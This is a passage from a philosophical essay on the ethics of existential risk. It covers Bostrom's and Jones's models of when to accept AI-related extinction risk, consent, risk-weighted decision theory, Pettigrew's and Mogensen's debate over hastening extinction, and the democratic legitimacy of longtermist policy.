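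The assumption that the technology would immediately end all deaths is extreme. If it prevented only a tenth of them, a year's delay would break even by lowering the risk by about 0.07 points. Counting deaths also doesn't account for how much life each person loses. Most people who die in a given year are old. If the technology would have given each of them ten more years, while extinction would take an average of forty from everyone, a year's delay would need to lower the risk by only about 0.18 points. But if the technology would make people young again and let them live for centuries, an eighty-year-old who died just before its release would lose about as much as anyone else, and the required reduction would again be 0.7 points. The comparison also leaves out illness during the delay, any improvement in the quality of later life, and the possibility that people care less about benefits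 in the distant future.

Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that the priority of reducing existential risk depends on whose lives count. For someone who wants to maximize well-being over the whole future, even very long delays in technological progress are worthwhile if they make humanity safer. For someone who cares only about existing people, extinction would cost each of them perhaps forty years of life, which he thought comparable to other great tragedies such as poverty and disease. Reducing the risk would then be very important but would not override everything else. He added that some people alive today might live long enough to benefit from radical life extension, which would give them an interest in faster progress as well as in safety.

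### Bostrom's models of when to launch superintelligence

More than twenty years later, Bostrom works out this second possibility in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Superintelligence here means AI that could greatly speed up medical progress, among other things. He compares developing it to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

In his simplest model, people can expect another 40 years of life without superintelligence. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence has probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, the launch raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

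The threshold depends heavily on how people value very long lives. If they discount future years at 3% a year, which Bostrom treats as a medium rate, his formulas imply that 1,400 expected years are worth only about 33 years now and the ordinary 40 years are worth 18. The threshold then falls to about 44%. Without discounting, it would be about 33% if the technology added only 20 years to people's lives.

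Life expectancy is also an average, so it does not reflect how many people survive. Bostrom notes that *x* could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A launch certain to kill a random 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would count as an improvement, because average life expectancy would rise to 56 years. Even contractualists who judge by each person's prospects might have trouble rejecting it, since everyone would have the same improved life expectancy beforehand.

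In the more useful models, people can delay launch while safety research lowers the risk. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay by Bostrom's formula is about eight months. The best delay is about nine years if the chance starts at 50%, and zero if it starts at 5%. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, also found that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity, since waiting leaves it exposed to other dangers. He found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

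Bostrom's short delays result partly from a simplification. To get a life expectancy of 40 years, he assumes that everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year. That would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year of waiting. He estimates elsewhere in the paper that 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year. Most people alive today are likely to die decades from now, so a short delay costs far fewer lives than the model assumes. If we put the actual death rate into the same formula, the best delay for a 20% initial risk rises from eight months to about eleven years. (This is slightly too long, because the people now alive will die at a faster rate as they age.)

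Bostrom also tests what happens if people value each additional year of life less than the one before. He assumes a modest degree of caution, based on health economics research. On a simple reading, a person with those preferences would accept a 40% chance of immediate death in exchange for doubling her remaining lifespan. Many people would refuse that offer, and they would want a longer delay than Bostrom's models support.

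He expects safety research to progress fastest once an advanced system exists and researchers can test it. His rough advice is therefore to reach that point quickly and then, if necessary, pause briefly, often for months or a few years, before using the system widely. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause and use its lead for extra precautions, since the pause would end when a competitor caught up. A government or international ban could last longer, but it could also push research into secrecy, move it into the military or become permanent.

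Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and in the forum version he says he set aside the interests of possible future people to keep the paper short. Despite these caveats, in the paper's models, counting only the living doesn't always favour caution. People who reject longtermism because it would burden the present generation too heavily may find that present people's interests support taking a risk of extinction that longtermists would never accept.

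### Trading extinction risk for economic growth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for a technology that makes people much richer but doesn't make them live longer. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of ending humanity. He says he made up the risk figure, and he chose a very high growth rate to give AI the benefit of the doubt.

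The model compares consumption with the value of being alive. For the average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times the $40,000 that she consumes. A 1% risk of losing it is therefore as bad for her as losing 6% of her consumption. Using AI raises her consumption by 10%, so it is worth the risk. As she gets richer, however, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to her consumption. She should stop using AI when that year is worth ten times what she consumes, because the 1% risk then cancels out the 10% gain.

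How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this rate with a coefficient of risk aversion. When it is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. When it is 2 or more, well-being has an upper limit, no matter how rich the person becomes.

| Risk aversion | Years of using AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
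|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the loss in the first year is equivalent to 12% of consumption, while the gain is only 10%. Society should then stop at once, whichever row is correct. Whether a gamble on humanity's survival is reasonable or foolish therefore depends on small differences in assumptions that nobody can measure well.

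Jones makes an exception for AI that reduces mortality. Extra years of life do not lose value as quickly as extra consumption, and they can be compared directly with the years lost to extinction. Even cautious people might then accept a large risk, for the same reason as in Bostrom's models.

The size of future generations cancels out in Jones's model and does not make it more cautious, because Jones assumes that future people would enjoy the higher consumption forever as well as bear the risk of never existing. This result holds only if the technology cannot be made safer first. If a delay would reduce the danger, later generations could have both the wealth and the safety, and only the people alive during the delay would miss out. Houlden (2024) extends Jones's model by adding the option of pausing. After he corrected an error in his code in 2025, a pause was optimal in his model in some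 cases.

### Whose interests count as present people's interests

Jones points out that poor people have more reason to gamble than rich ones, because extra consumption is worth more to them. With a risk aversion of 2 and an annual extinction risk of 2%, the average American should want to stop using AI immediately, but someone who consumes less than about $34,000 a year should want to continue for a while. Most people in the world consume less than that. A policy based on American averages could therefore forbid a gamble that most living people have reason to take.

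Bostrom expects old and sick people to prefer an earlier launch because they may not survive a delay, while people who are young, healthy and comfortable have less reason to hurry. He argues that giving priority to the worse off would favour launching sooner. It could favour launching later if the priority were for everyone to reach about seventy, since the young would then have the most to lose. But he rejects that view for a world in which old people could regain their health.

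The break-even figure of 0.7 points averages very different interests. A healthy 20-year-old has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying in the next year, so a year's delay is good for her if it lowers the risk of extinction by even a tenth of a percentage point. A patient with a 10% chance of dying in that year benefits only if the risk falls by about ten points. A delay that lowers the risk by two points saves lives overall, but it reduces that patient's chance of survival for the benefit of healthier people.

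## Consent and other people's attitudes to risk

A patient who freely gives up her own chance of treatment to make everyone else safer can hardly complain that she was wronged. If everyone affected by a measure against existential risk agreed to it, most objections to burdening them would disappear. Nobody can get that agreement, so defenders of such measures have looked for a substitute.

### Why nobody can get everyone's consent

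In the medical case, releasing the technology exposes eight billion people to a slightly higher risk of death. If release required everyone's consent, one refusal would keep the treatment from a million patients. If withholding the technology also required everyone's consent, one patient's refusal would rule out withholding it. The inventors have to do one or the other, so if both required unanimous consent, these refusals would leave them with no permissible option.

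If consent were required only for creating a risk, and not for failing to prevent one, the inventors could keep quiet without asking anybody. But anyone could then veto any vaccine laboratory or power station, while the people who would die without these facilities would have no say. A government that leaves its citizens unprotected against pandemics also exposes them to a danger they never agreed to face.

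Future people can't be asked at all. Waiting until they are born doesn't help, because today's decision affects which of them will exist.

Actual consent can still reduce the number of people who bear a burden unwillingly. Volunteers could live in the refuges that Shulman and Thornley describe, and a researcher who accepts a salary to leave a dangerous field has agreed to the exchange. However, the taxpayers who fund the refuge and the salary may not have agreed to pay for them.

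### Hypothetical consent, institutions and compensation

Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to if asked under suitable conditions, and it depends heavily on those conditions. Patients who know they are ill would refuse to let the inventors withhold the technology. John Harsanyi and John Rawls instead imagined people choosing principles without knowing who they will turn out to be, a device that Buchak also uses in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017). A person in that position has a one-in-8,000 chance of being a patient. Releasing the technology raises her chance of survival by about 12.5 in a million through the treatment and lowers it by one in a million through the risk of extinction. She would choose release however cautious she is, because it makes her more likely to live. If possible future people also took part, it would be unclear what they were choosing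 between, because some of them would never exist.

It is also doubtful that such an agreement justifies anything by itself. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because the patient would probably agree, but that justification depends on the patient being unable to answer and the operation being for his own good. If the patient is awake and refuses, the surgeon can't justify operating by saying that the patient would have agreed in other circumstances. In the medical case, the patients are awake and the inventors would be acting for other people's benefit.

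People can also consent through institutions, by accepting a procedure for making decisions instead of each decision. This is a better model for taxes and public safety, though few people ever agreed to the institutions that govern them, and foreigners and future generations have no vote. A private group can't claim even this much. (Whether democratic authorisation can make up for the missing consent is a question about political authority.)

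Compensation works well for financial losses. If a government bans a profitable line of research and pays the firms what they lost, the firms may still dislike the ban, but they are no worse off. The government can't compensate someone who dies. Paying people in advance for a risk is more promising, but at $7 million per statistical life, compensating each patient for a lost 10% chance of survival would cost $700,000, and many dying people would rather have the chance. Future generations, who have the most to gain according to longtermists, can help pay only through debts that the present generation leaves them.

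### Choosing a gamble for someone else

Decision-makers who can't ask people what risks they would accept can still try to avoid gambles those people would refuse. People differ in how much weight they give to bad outcomes. Thoma (2022), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, describes a choice between a treatment that is certain to shorten a patient's life by two years and one with a 10% chance of shortening it by eighteen. The second shortens life less on average, by 1.8 years, but many people would prefer the first, and neither choice seems irrational. If both are reasonable, a doctor choosing for a patient needs to know whose *risk attitude* to use.

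Buchak thinks that when you choose for someone else, you should use their attitude to risk if you know it, and otherwise the most cautious attitude a reasonable person could have. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, recounts one of her examples, in which an acquaintance is in pain from either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm completely but make a pulled muscle intensely painful, whereas ice would leave him in mild or moderate pain. Buchak thinks you should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely, because he could fairly object to the gamble of using heat.

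Thoma reports Luc Bovens's view that it is reasonable to choose more cautiously for other people than they would choose for themselves, even if they are rational and well informed. She suggests that the duty to defer to people's own attitudes to risk may be stronger for a proxy, who makes a decision that would ordinarily be the patient's, than for an official whose policies affect many people. The inventors are more like the official, although nobody appointed them.

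### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, explains a formal theory of these attitudes, *risk-weighted expected utility*. For a gamble with two outcomes, the value is

worse outcome + *r*(*p*) × (better outcome − worse outcome),

where *p* is the probability of the better outcome. The person is guaranteed at least the worse outcome, and the formula adds the possible improvement, weighted by a function *r* that represents her attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², she is cautious, and a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of its value.

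Suppose humanity's survival leads to a future worth +100 with probability 0.6 and to one worth −100 with probability 0.4, while extinction is worth 0. The expected utility of survival is 60 − 40 = +20, so survival is better than extinction. With the same probabilities and outcome values, a cautious chooser whose risk function is *r*(*p*) = *p*² values survival at −100 + 0.36 × 200 = −28 and so prefers extinction. This chooser would prefer survival only if the good future's probability were above about 71%.

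This degree of caution gives the worse half of the possibilities three times as much weight as the better half. Buchak thinks five times is still reasonable, though close to the limit. She adds that risk attitudes matter less when a gamble is repeated. Even a fairly cautious person should choose a long series of coin flips that each pay ten dollars or nothing over a guaranteed four dollars per flip, because her average winnings will almost certainly be close to five dollars. The survival of humanity is a single gamble whose outcomes differ enormously, so reasonable people may disagree about it a great deal.

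Buchak applies the theory to climate policy and concludes that people today should make large sacrifices to reduce even a fairly small risk of disaster.

### Pettigrew's argument for hastening extinction

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, reaches a more disturbing conclusion. He imagines a donor choosing between a Happy Future Fund, which lowers the probability of extinction, and a Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a peaceful and painless end to humanity. Either donation changes the probability of extinction by one in 100,000. (Pettigrew writes "one in ten thousand", but his formulas use the smaller figure.) He measures value as total human happiness minus suffering, in years of extraordinarily happy life. The last column of the table shows how much weight a moderately cautious donor, with *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.5, gives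 each future. This donor would value a 50% chance of a hundred units about as much as 35 units for certain.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight for the cautious donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

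A cautious donor gives the happy future only about a fifth as much weight as the miserable one, even though it is a hundred times as likely. Her caution raises the weight of the miserable future by half and divides that of the happy one by more than three hundred. A gift to the Happy Future Fund has an expected value of about a billion happy years, but by her weighting it makes things worse by the equivalent of about nine million happy years, so she should give to the Quiet End Foundation.

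The result is sensitive to its assumptions. If the miserable future had a probability of one in 30 million instead of one in ten million, the same donor would prefer the Happy Future Fund, and nobody can estimate such probabilities to within a factor of three. Tripling the value of the happy future would also reverse the result for this donor. The result is harder to reverse for more cautious donors, and for one with an exponent of 1.6, even making the happy future eight times as good would not be enough.

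So far the argument applies only to cautious donors. To extend it to everyone, Pettigrew describes eight hikers roped together on a mountain. The leader has to decide whether to continue up a dangerous section, where a fall would badly injure them all, and she can't consult the others. She knows that five of the eight would continue and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. He concludes that anyone making a choice that could harm people should combine the risk attitudes of everyone affected and give extra weight to the cautious ones. Most people are cautious, and future people probably will be too, so even a bold donor should choose as a cautious one would.

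Pettigrew doesn't recommend extinction. He says he doesn't know what to conclude, and expects many readers to take the result as a reason to reject the longtermists' theory of value or their consequentialism.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, argue instead that the hikers' leader should turn back because she would otherwise expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but promising procedure on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing how cautious the patient generally is. Their explanation seems better, since the patient's agreement matters more than any estimate of his attitude to risk. It also weakens the case for the Quiet End Foundation, because they doubt that anyone could bring about extinction by voluntary means.

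They add that even a very cautious donor could do better by working directly against the causes of a miserable future, such as permanent totalitarianism. For any given reduction in the probability of that future, raising the chance of a good or middling future is better than raising the chance of extinction.

### Mogensen's reply

Mogensen disputes the premise that respecting other people's attitudes to risk means combining them and applying the result to total welfare. He grants for the sake of argument that rational people may be cautious in the way Buchak describes.

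In the 2022 version of the paper, Mogensen imagines two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who both have the risk attitude *r*(*p*) = *p*². Each can have a welfare of 5 for certain, or someone can toss a coin to decide which of them gets 11 and which gets nothing. The coin toss guarantees a total of 11 instead of 10, so anyone who cares only about the total will choose it, whatever her attitude to risk. But for each of them the toss is worth only 0.5² × 11 = 2.75, so both prefer the certain 5. Mogensen thinks that anyone who tosses the coin anyway can't claim to respect their attitudes to risk, because to do that she would have to start from each person's own prospects. In the published version (2024), he makes the same point with lotteries that give the two people the same sets of prizes but swap who wins what, so that the argument doesn't depend on adding up welfare.

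Pettigrew's *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) replies that we have to justify to people the risk attitude we use, not the choice itself. Utilitarianism specifies what to value but not how to pursue it under uncertainty, so the risk attitude has to come from elsewhere, and the one people share is easy to defend to them. If they object that they all preferred the other option, we can answer that they were considering their own welfare, while we were considering total welfare.

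Mogensen has a good answer to this. If several risk attitudes are equally rational and only good outcomes matter, a consequentialist has no reason to prefer the attitude of the people affected. Any such reason must come from respect for those people, and it is hard to see why respect would require using their risk attitude while ignoring what they all want. In the coin case, the appeal to their shared attitude is especially weak because every other attitude would have led to the same choice.

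Starting from each person's prospects creates a different problem when the population isn't fixed. Someone who exists only if humanity survives has no level of welfare in the outcome where it dies out, so the value of the gamble to her is undefined. One could set her welfare there at zero, but Mogensen doesn't find it credible that people who never exist have a level of welfare, any more than they have a height. One could also calculate her prospects assuming she exists, but he shows that this can make an option look worse just because it adds a person with a life worth living. In his example, the addition lowers the option's value from 6.67 to 4.56. The remaining possibility is to consider only people who are certain to exist, but then respect for attitudes to risk gives us little guidance about the distant future.

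In *Risking Future Generations* (2018), Kumar resists the idea that our duties about risks to later generations are owed to nobody. Even if he is right, we still need a way to compare a gamble with never existing. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh raise a further difficulty. Suppose you can have a child now, who will be cautious but may have a very unhappy life, or a different child later, who will love risk but is certain to have a merely satisfactory life. Each child's attitude to risk would favour having had the other, so you will have chosen wrongly either way.

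Mogensen's reply succeeds against the claim that *respect* for other people should lead utilitarians to favour extinction, but it doesn't answer Pettigrew's argument about donors who are cautious themselves. A utilitarian who applies her own risk attitude to the total still gets −28 for survival in the simple example, without appealing to anyone else's preferences. To avoid favouring extinction, she has to reject that use of her attitude, dispute the figures or, as Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest, find a better way to prevent a miserable future.

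Mogensen's objection is also clearest when everyone affected wants the same thing. When their interests conflict, looking at each person's prospects doesn't guarantee a respectful result. Suppose everyone in the medical case has the attitude *r*(*p*) = *p*², and we count only the living. If we apply this attitude to the total number of lives, the technology would almost certainly save about 100,000 people, and the one-in-a-million risk of extinction counts about double, as 16,000 lives, so releasing it is clearly better. But if we first work out what the technology is worth to each person, a patient's 10% chance of survival is worth only 1% of a life to her. A million patients then gain the equivalent of 10,000 lives, less than the 16,000 that everyone else loses, so adding up individual prospects favours withholding the technology. Every patient wants it released, yet her own caution becomes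 a reason to deny it to her. Mogensen doesn't say that prospects must be added up in this way, and a contractualist would refuse to.

### Preferences about one's own life and about the world

Pettigrew considers whether many people's desire for humanity to continue could justify supporting the Happy Future Fund, and replies that they want it to continue only if the future is good on balance. It is less clear that others should defer to a person's preference about how the world should go than to a preference about that person's own prospects.

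Two people might object to a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses. One lives next door and doesn't want to risk infection. The other lives on another continent, faces no danger from the laboratory and thinks that such research is wrong. The neighbour has a claim to some deference because the laboratory puts her own life at risk, and she may reasonably be more cautious than the scientists are. If they assured her that the risk was worth taking for her own good, they would be putting their judgement in place of hers on a matter that is hers to decide. Mogensen connects respect for people's attitudes to risk with this familiar objection to paternalism.

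The distant critic may be right about the research, and the scientists should listen to her arguments. But if they reject those arguments, they aren't making a decision about *her* life. If her disapproval counted as a refusal of consent, anyone could veto other people's conduct by disapproving of it strongly enough. Likewise, a longtermist who wants humanity to survive for a billion years doesn't gain a say over a patient's treatment because he cares about future people.

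A government need not always defer to people's preferences, even those about their own prospects. Pettigrew thinks it may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people are too cautious to accept the danger. Their preferences deserve extra weight but don't give them a veto. It can also be hard to tell whether a preference is about one's own prospects. A parent's wish that her children outlive her is about other people, but her own life goes much worse if they don't. Her wish that there be people in a million years is much closer to an opinion about the world.

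In the medical case, the objection to paternalism explains only part of what is wrong. It applies to the eight billion people the inventors say they are protecting, some of whom might willingly accept a one-in-a-million risk so that the technology exists if they ever fall ill. The patients' complaint is that the inventors are denying them a chance of survival for the sake of other people, not that the inventors have misjudged which gamble would be best for them. Learning more about the patients' attitudes to risk would not answer that complaint.

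## Acting for everyone on a moral view that few hold

Suppose the inventors are right that future people count as much as the living, and that withholding the technology would be better. A patient could grant this and still ask what entitles the inventors to decide, as Estlund asks of experts. Most of the people affected don't share the inventors' moral view, and they aren't being unreasonable.

Someone who reasonably rejects longtermism can still object to policies that depend on it, however much longtermists think is at stake. A ruler who believes that heretics suffer forever thinks even more is at stake than longtermists do. If he is right, he could save millions of people from endless torment by suppressing a false religion. Liberals think he may not do this even if his doctrine is true, because his subjects can reasonably reject it.

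### Legitimacy and public justification

A government's legitimacy is its right to rule. Schmidt and Barrett describe three common accounts of where that right comes from. Some philosophers think it depends on the consent of the governed. Others think a government acts legitimately when its decisions come from a fair democratic procedure. Rawls and his followers require *public justification*, which means that all reasonable people who live under a constitution or law must have sufficient reason to accept it, despite their different values and beliefs.

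Reasonable people, in this sense, are those who want to live with others on fair terms, though they can be wrong about many things. A Catholic, a utilitarian and someone who thinks nobody loses by never being born can all accept a tax that pays for pandemic defences, since a pandemic could kill them and the people they love. But suppose the tax pays for a refuge that would save almost nobody alive today, and the only argument for it is the value of 10¹⁶ future lives. The person who thinks nobody loses by never being born has no reason of her own to accept that tax.

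If every policy had to pass this test, governments could do very little. Rawls applied it mainly to the constitution and to questions of basic justice, which leaves voters and their representatives to settle ordinary spending. An elected parliament could therefore fund the refuge even though some taxpayers reject the reasons for it, much as it funds opera. The objection is far stronger against a group that no democratic procedure has authorized. The saboteurs would be forcing their moral view on everyone else, and the inventors, by keeping quiet, would prevent anyone from arguing with them.

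Releasing the technology would not be neutral either, because someone who thinks future people count equally could reasonably object to the added risk of extinction. Whatever the inventors do, they will act on a view that some reasonable people reject. This is a good reason to give the decision to a body that those people have some say in choosing, such as a medicines regulator that answers to an elected legislature.

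### Cremer and Kemp on who studies existential risk

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) make a related complaint about the academic field of existential risk studies, where both worked. They call its most influential outlook the "techno-utopian approach", which combines strong longtermism, total utilitarianism and transhumanism (the view that ways of living beyond present human limits are worth exploring). They acknowledge that not every author accepts all of these ideas, but they think the combination is a fringe position that has shaped the field's best-known books and papers.

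Cremer and Kemp's evidence for calling this moral view fringe is suggestive but thin. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, and only some of those will be total utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% of respondents were men. Neither figure is much evidence of what the general public believes. Cremer and Kemp also say that being unrepresentative doesn't make a view wrong. They object to relying on a single contested view, especially when its holders advise governments.

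Critics argue that the definitions used in existential risk research contain contested values. Bostrom came to count a permanent failure to reach *technological maturity*, roughly the greatest feasible control over nature, as an existential catastrophe. A society that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress would then belong in the same category as extinction through nuclear war, though many people would not call such a society a catastrophe.

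Ord's definition looks more neutral because it refers to humanity's potential without specifying it. He suggests that humanity first make itself safe and then decide what to aim for during a "Long Reflection". Cremer and Kemp reply that we can't identify the threats to our potential until we know what that potential is. This objection is weak when the threat is extinction, which they agree almost everyone wants to avoid. It matters much more for proposals to stop a dangerous technology, because someone who regards stagnation as a catastrophe will be reluctant to stop any technology. Cremer and Kemp suspect that this is partly why Ord's book recommends research on making AI safe instead of delaying or halting AI, though they recognise that such advice can also come from a practical belief that a halt would fail.

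### Private money

Cremer and Kemp also object that a few very rich people fund much of the field. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy, a foundation set up by a Facebook co-founder and his wife, had given about $37 million to projects on global catastrophic risks, $99 million to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $196 million to work on risks from AI, not all of it about existential risk. Elon Musk gave $10 million to launch the Future of Life Institute and sat on the advisory board of a Cambridge research centre.

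Open Philanthropy's grants total about $330 million. The United States government spends that much in roughly half an hour, but in a small field it can determine which questions people study and who can make a career of studying them. A funder can influence a field's conclusions by choosing which researchers to fund, without telling them what to conclude. Some of those researchers then advise officials who control far larger budgets.

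Funding research and argument does not impose a donor's view on anyone, because other people can reject the arguments. Paying for something that directly changes everyone's circumstances is different. Cremer and Kemp discuss proposals to cool the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere. If a war or disaster interrupted the spraying for long, temperatures would rise abruptly. A billionaire who paid for such a scheme would be choosing the climate for everybody, however good his reasons. Funding lobbyists and policy advisers falls in between. Officials can refuse, but the donor has much more influence over a shared decision than other citizens do.

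Cremer and Kemp propose that researchers study how likely catastrophes are separately from how bad they would be, and state their moral assumptions openly. They want the field to recruit people with more varied backgrounds and values. They also want citizens' assemblies to examine its policy recommendations, and a wider group of ordinary citizens to then approve them. It seems reasonable to require this process before drastic policies are adopted, but requiring it before anyone recommends them would be much stricter than anything we ask of other advocates. Nobody expects doctors, for example, to get an assembly's permission before they call for a tobacco ban.

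They also expect democracy to act as a safeguard, because they think ordinary citizens would almost certainly refuse to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of an intergalactic future. That is plausible when the voters might be among the billion, but democracy protects small groups less well. In the medical case, the patients would be heavily outvoted if everyone else cared more about their own slightly greater safety.

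### Abolitionists and other minorities

One reply is that many moral views we now admire began with a few people. In 1787, twelve men in London founded a society to campaign against the slave trade. Campaigners for animals are still a minority almost everywhere. If nobody could act on a moral view until most people held it, moral progress would be nearly impossible.

The British abolitionists mostly acted by persuading people. They published pamphlets, collected petitions and refused to buy sugar grown by slaves, and after twenty years Parliament banned the slave trade. Longtermists can use the same methods without violating anyone's right to disagree.

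Some opponents of slavery went further and broke the law to help slaves escape. That seems right, but it doesn't support the saboteurs. Although abolitionists were a minority among those with political power, they acted for the people slavery affected most, who already believed they should be free and wanted the help. The saboteurs would be taking a treatment away from patients who want it, on behalf of billions who have not asked them to.

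Animals are more like future people, because they can't vote or explain what they want. But someone who rescues a hen from a battery cage can point to a particular creature that is suffering, which nobody can do for people who are never born.

We tend to remember the minorities who turned out to be right, but other small groups have been just as certain that they should suppress heresy or sterilise people they considered unfit. A rule that let any sufficiently confident minority override everyone else would have empowered those groups too.

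### How many people share the view

Most people agree that human extinction would be bad. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans, and 78% said so. But someone might think so solely because of the people who would die, so the researchers also tested whether people share Parfit's view that extinction would be far worse than a catastrophe that humanity survived.

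Researchers asked 1,251 British participants to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said which of the two steps was greater. Someone who thinks mainly about the deaths should choose the step from no catastrophe to 80%, while someone who thinks mainly about the lost future should choose the step from 80% to 100%. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the question and repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. The table gives the share who thought the step to extinction was greater.

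| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes alone | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophes leave people unable to have children instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| With a reminder that humanity could have a long future if it survives | 50% | 39% |
| The future would be very long and far better than today | 77% | 67% |

These percentages leave out participants who ranked the outcomes differently. If we include them, the British figures are 19% for the plain question, 39% with the reminder and 67% for the very good future.

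In both countries, a few sentences of text doubled the share of people who thought extinction uniquely bad. This gives longtermists some reason to say that people come to agree with them as soon as they think about the future, but an answer that changes so easily is hardly a settled conviction. The highest figures also depend on a future that the researchers described as better than today "in every conceivable way", whereas the Americans in the earlier study expected the future to be only about as good as the present. And a person can think extinction uniquely bad without thinking that living people should give up much to prevent it.

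Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked Americans more directly about priorities. Of 185 respondents, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". The median respondent wanted to spend 11% of global income on it. But when another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

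Many respondents also seem to have contradicted themselves. In the group where 63% wanted to make preventing extinction the highest priority, 71% said that extinction would have to be more likely than they believed it was to deserve that priority. If everyone answered both questions, at least a third gave incompatible answers. The format of the question also matters. When 1,000 Americans chose how to divide limited resources between preventing extinction and five other issues, they slightly favoured preventing extinction on average. In a further experiment, Coleman and colleagues spent ten to fifteen minutes teaching people to reason with expected value, but this didn't change the participants' priorities.

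These were small online samples from a few countries, so we can't infer from them what most of humanity thinks. They do suggest that concern about extinction is common, but that few people hold a stable view that preventing it matters more than almost anything else. A more modest concern for the future may already have majority support. Respondents often said extinction would be bad partly because we have a duty to protect future generations, and Schmidt and Barrett cite a survey in which most legal professionals and laypeople wanted the law to protect future people much more than it does.

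A policy can also be popular even if few people accept the longtermist argument for it. Voters may support monitoring for new viruses because they remember COVID-19. A longtermist who campaigns for the same programme for different reasons isn't imposing her view on them. But she can't treat their support as permission for something much larger. If voters would give up 1% of their income to protect themselves and their children, and she wants 20%, she needs another argument for the remaining 19%. Shulman and Thornley predict that voters would reject an argument that depends on the value of people who may never exist, and this looks plausible.

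### People who have no vote

Longtermists can argue that the democratic objection supports their own view. On Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 10¹⁴ future people, there could be more than 10,000 for every person alive today, and none of them can vote now. If democracy means that everyone affected by a decision should have some say in it, then the living are an unrepresentative minority of those who should have a say.

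Schmidt and Barrett discuss this argument and two replies to it. One appeals to the non-identity problem, which makes it unclear that our decisions leave any particular future person better or worse off. In the other, Ludvig Beckman argues that present governments don't rule future people, since future people can repeal the laws they inherit. This reply works well for taxes and constitutions, but not for nuclear waste or an escaped pathogen, which nobody can repeal. Extinction is a stranger case because it would leave no future people whom today's voters could have excluded.

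Giving future people an equal say would be absurd in practice, because their representatives would cast more than 99.99% of the votes and the living would never win. A more modest arrangement, such as a public official who speaks for later generations, would ensure that somebody raised their interests, but it would not give longtermists the right to act for them. Similarly, when a child needs someone to represent her in court, a judge appoints a guardian, and a stranger can't take on the role because he feels sure he knows what is good for her. Future people would also disagree among themselves, and some might care more about inheriting free institutions than about how many of them there are.

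A longtermist could instead argue that democracy has to give way when enough is at stake. Schmidt and Barrett report John Halstead's claim that this holds under nearly all major theories of democracy. They also discuss Ross Mittiga, who thinks emergencies change what counts as legitimate. Governments took powers during the COVID-19 pandemic that would have been illegitimate in normal times, and Mittiga suggests that climate change may be a similar emergency.

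According to Schmidt and Barrett, most theorists accept that a government can lose its legitimacy by behaving very badly, but few think it can gain legitimacy by doing enough good. Treating existential risk as an emergency also raises the problem of when the emergency would end. A pandemic passes, but the size of the future will be an argument for exceptional powers for as long as humanity has a future. Schmidt and Barrett think longtermists should be alarmed by a government that declares a permanent emergency, because it could turn into a dictatorship that never ends.

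Cremer and Kemp support this worry with history. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it became the basis for a vast surveillance network. The threat of nuclear war led the country to give the president alone the power to launch its nuclear weapons. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after the researchers accounted for each disaster's severity. That doesn't prove the provisions caused the deaths, since governments may use more of them when a disaster is going badly for other reasons.

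### A Rawlsian argument against requiring democracy

In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons argue that concern about existential risk weakens the case for democracy. They start from Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they will be or which generation they belong to. Rawls thinks these people would insist on equal basic liberties, including an equal right to vote.

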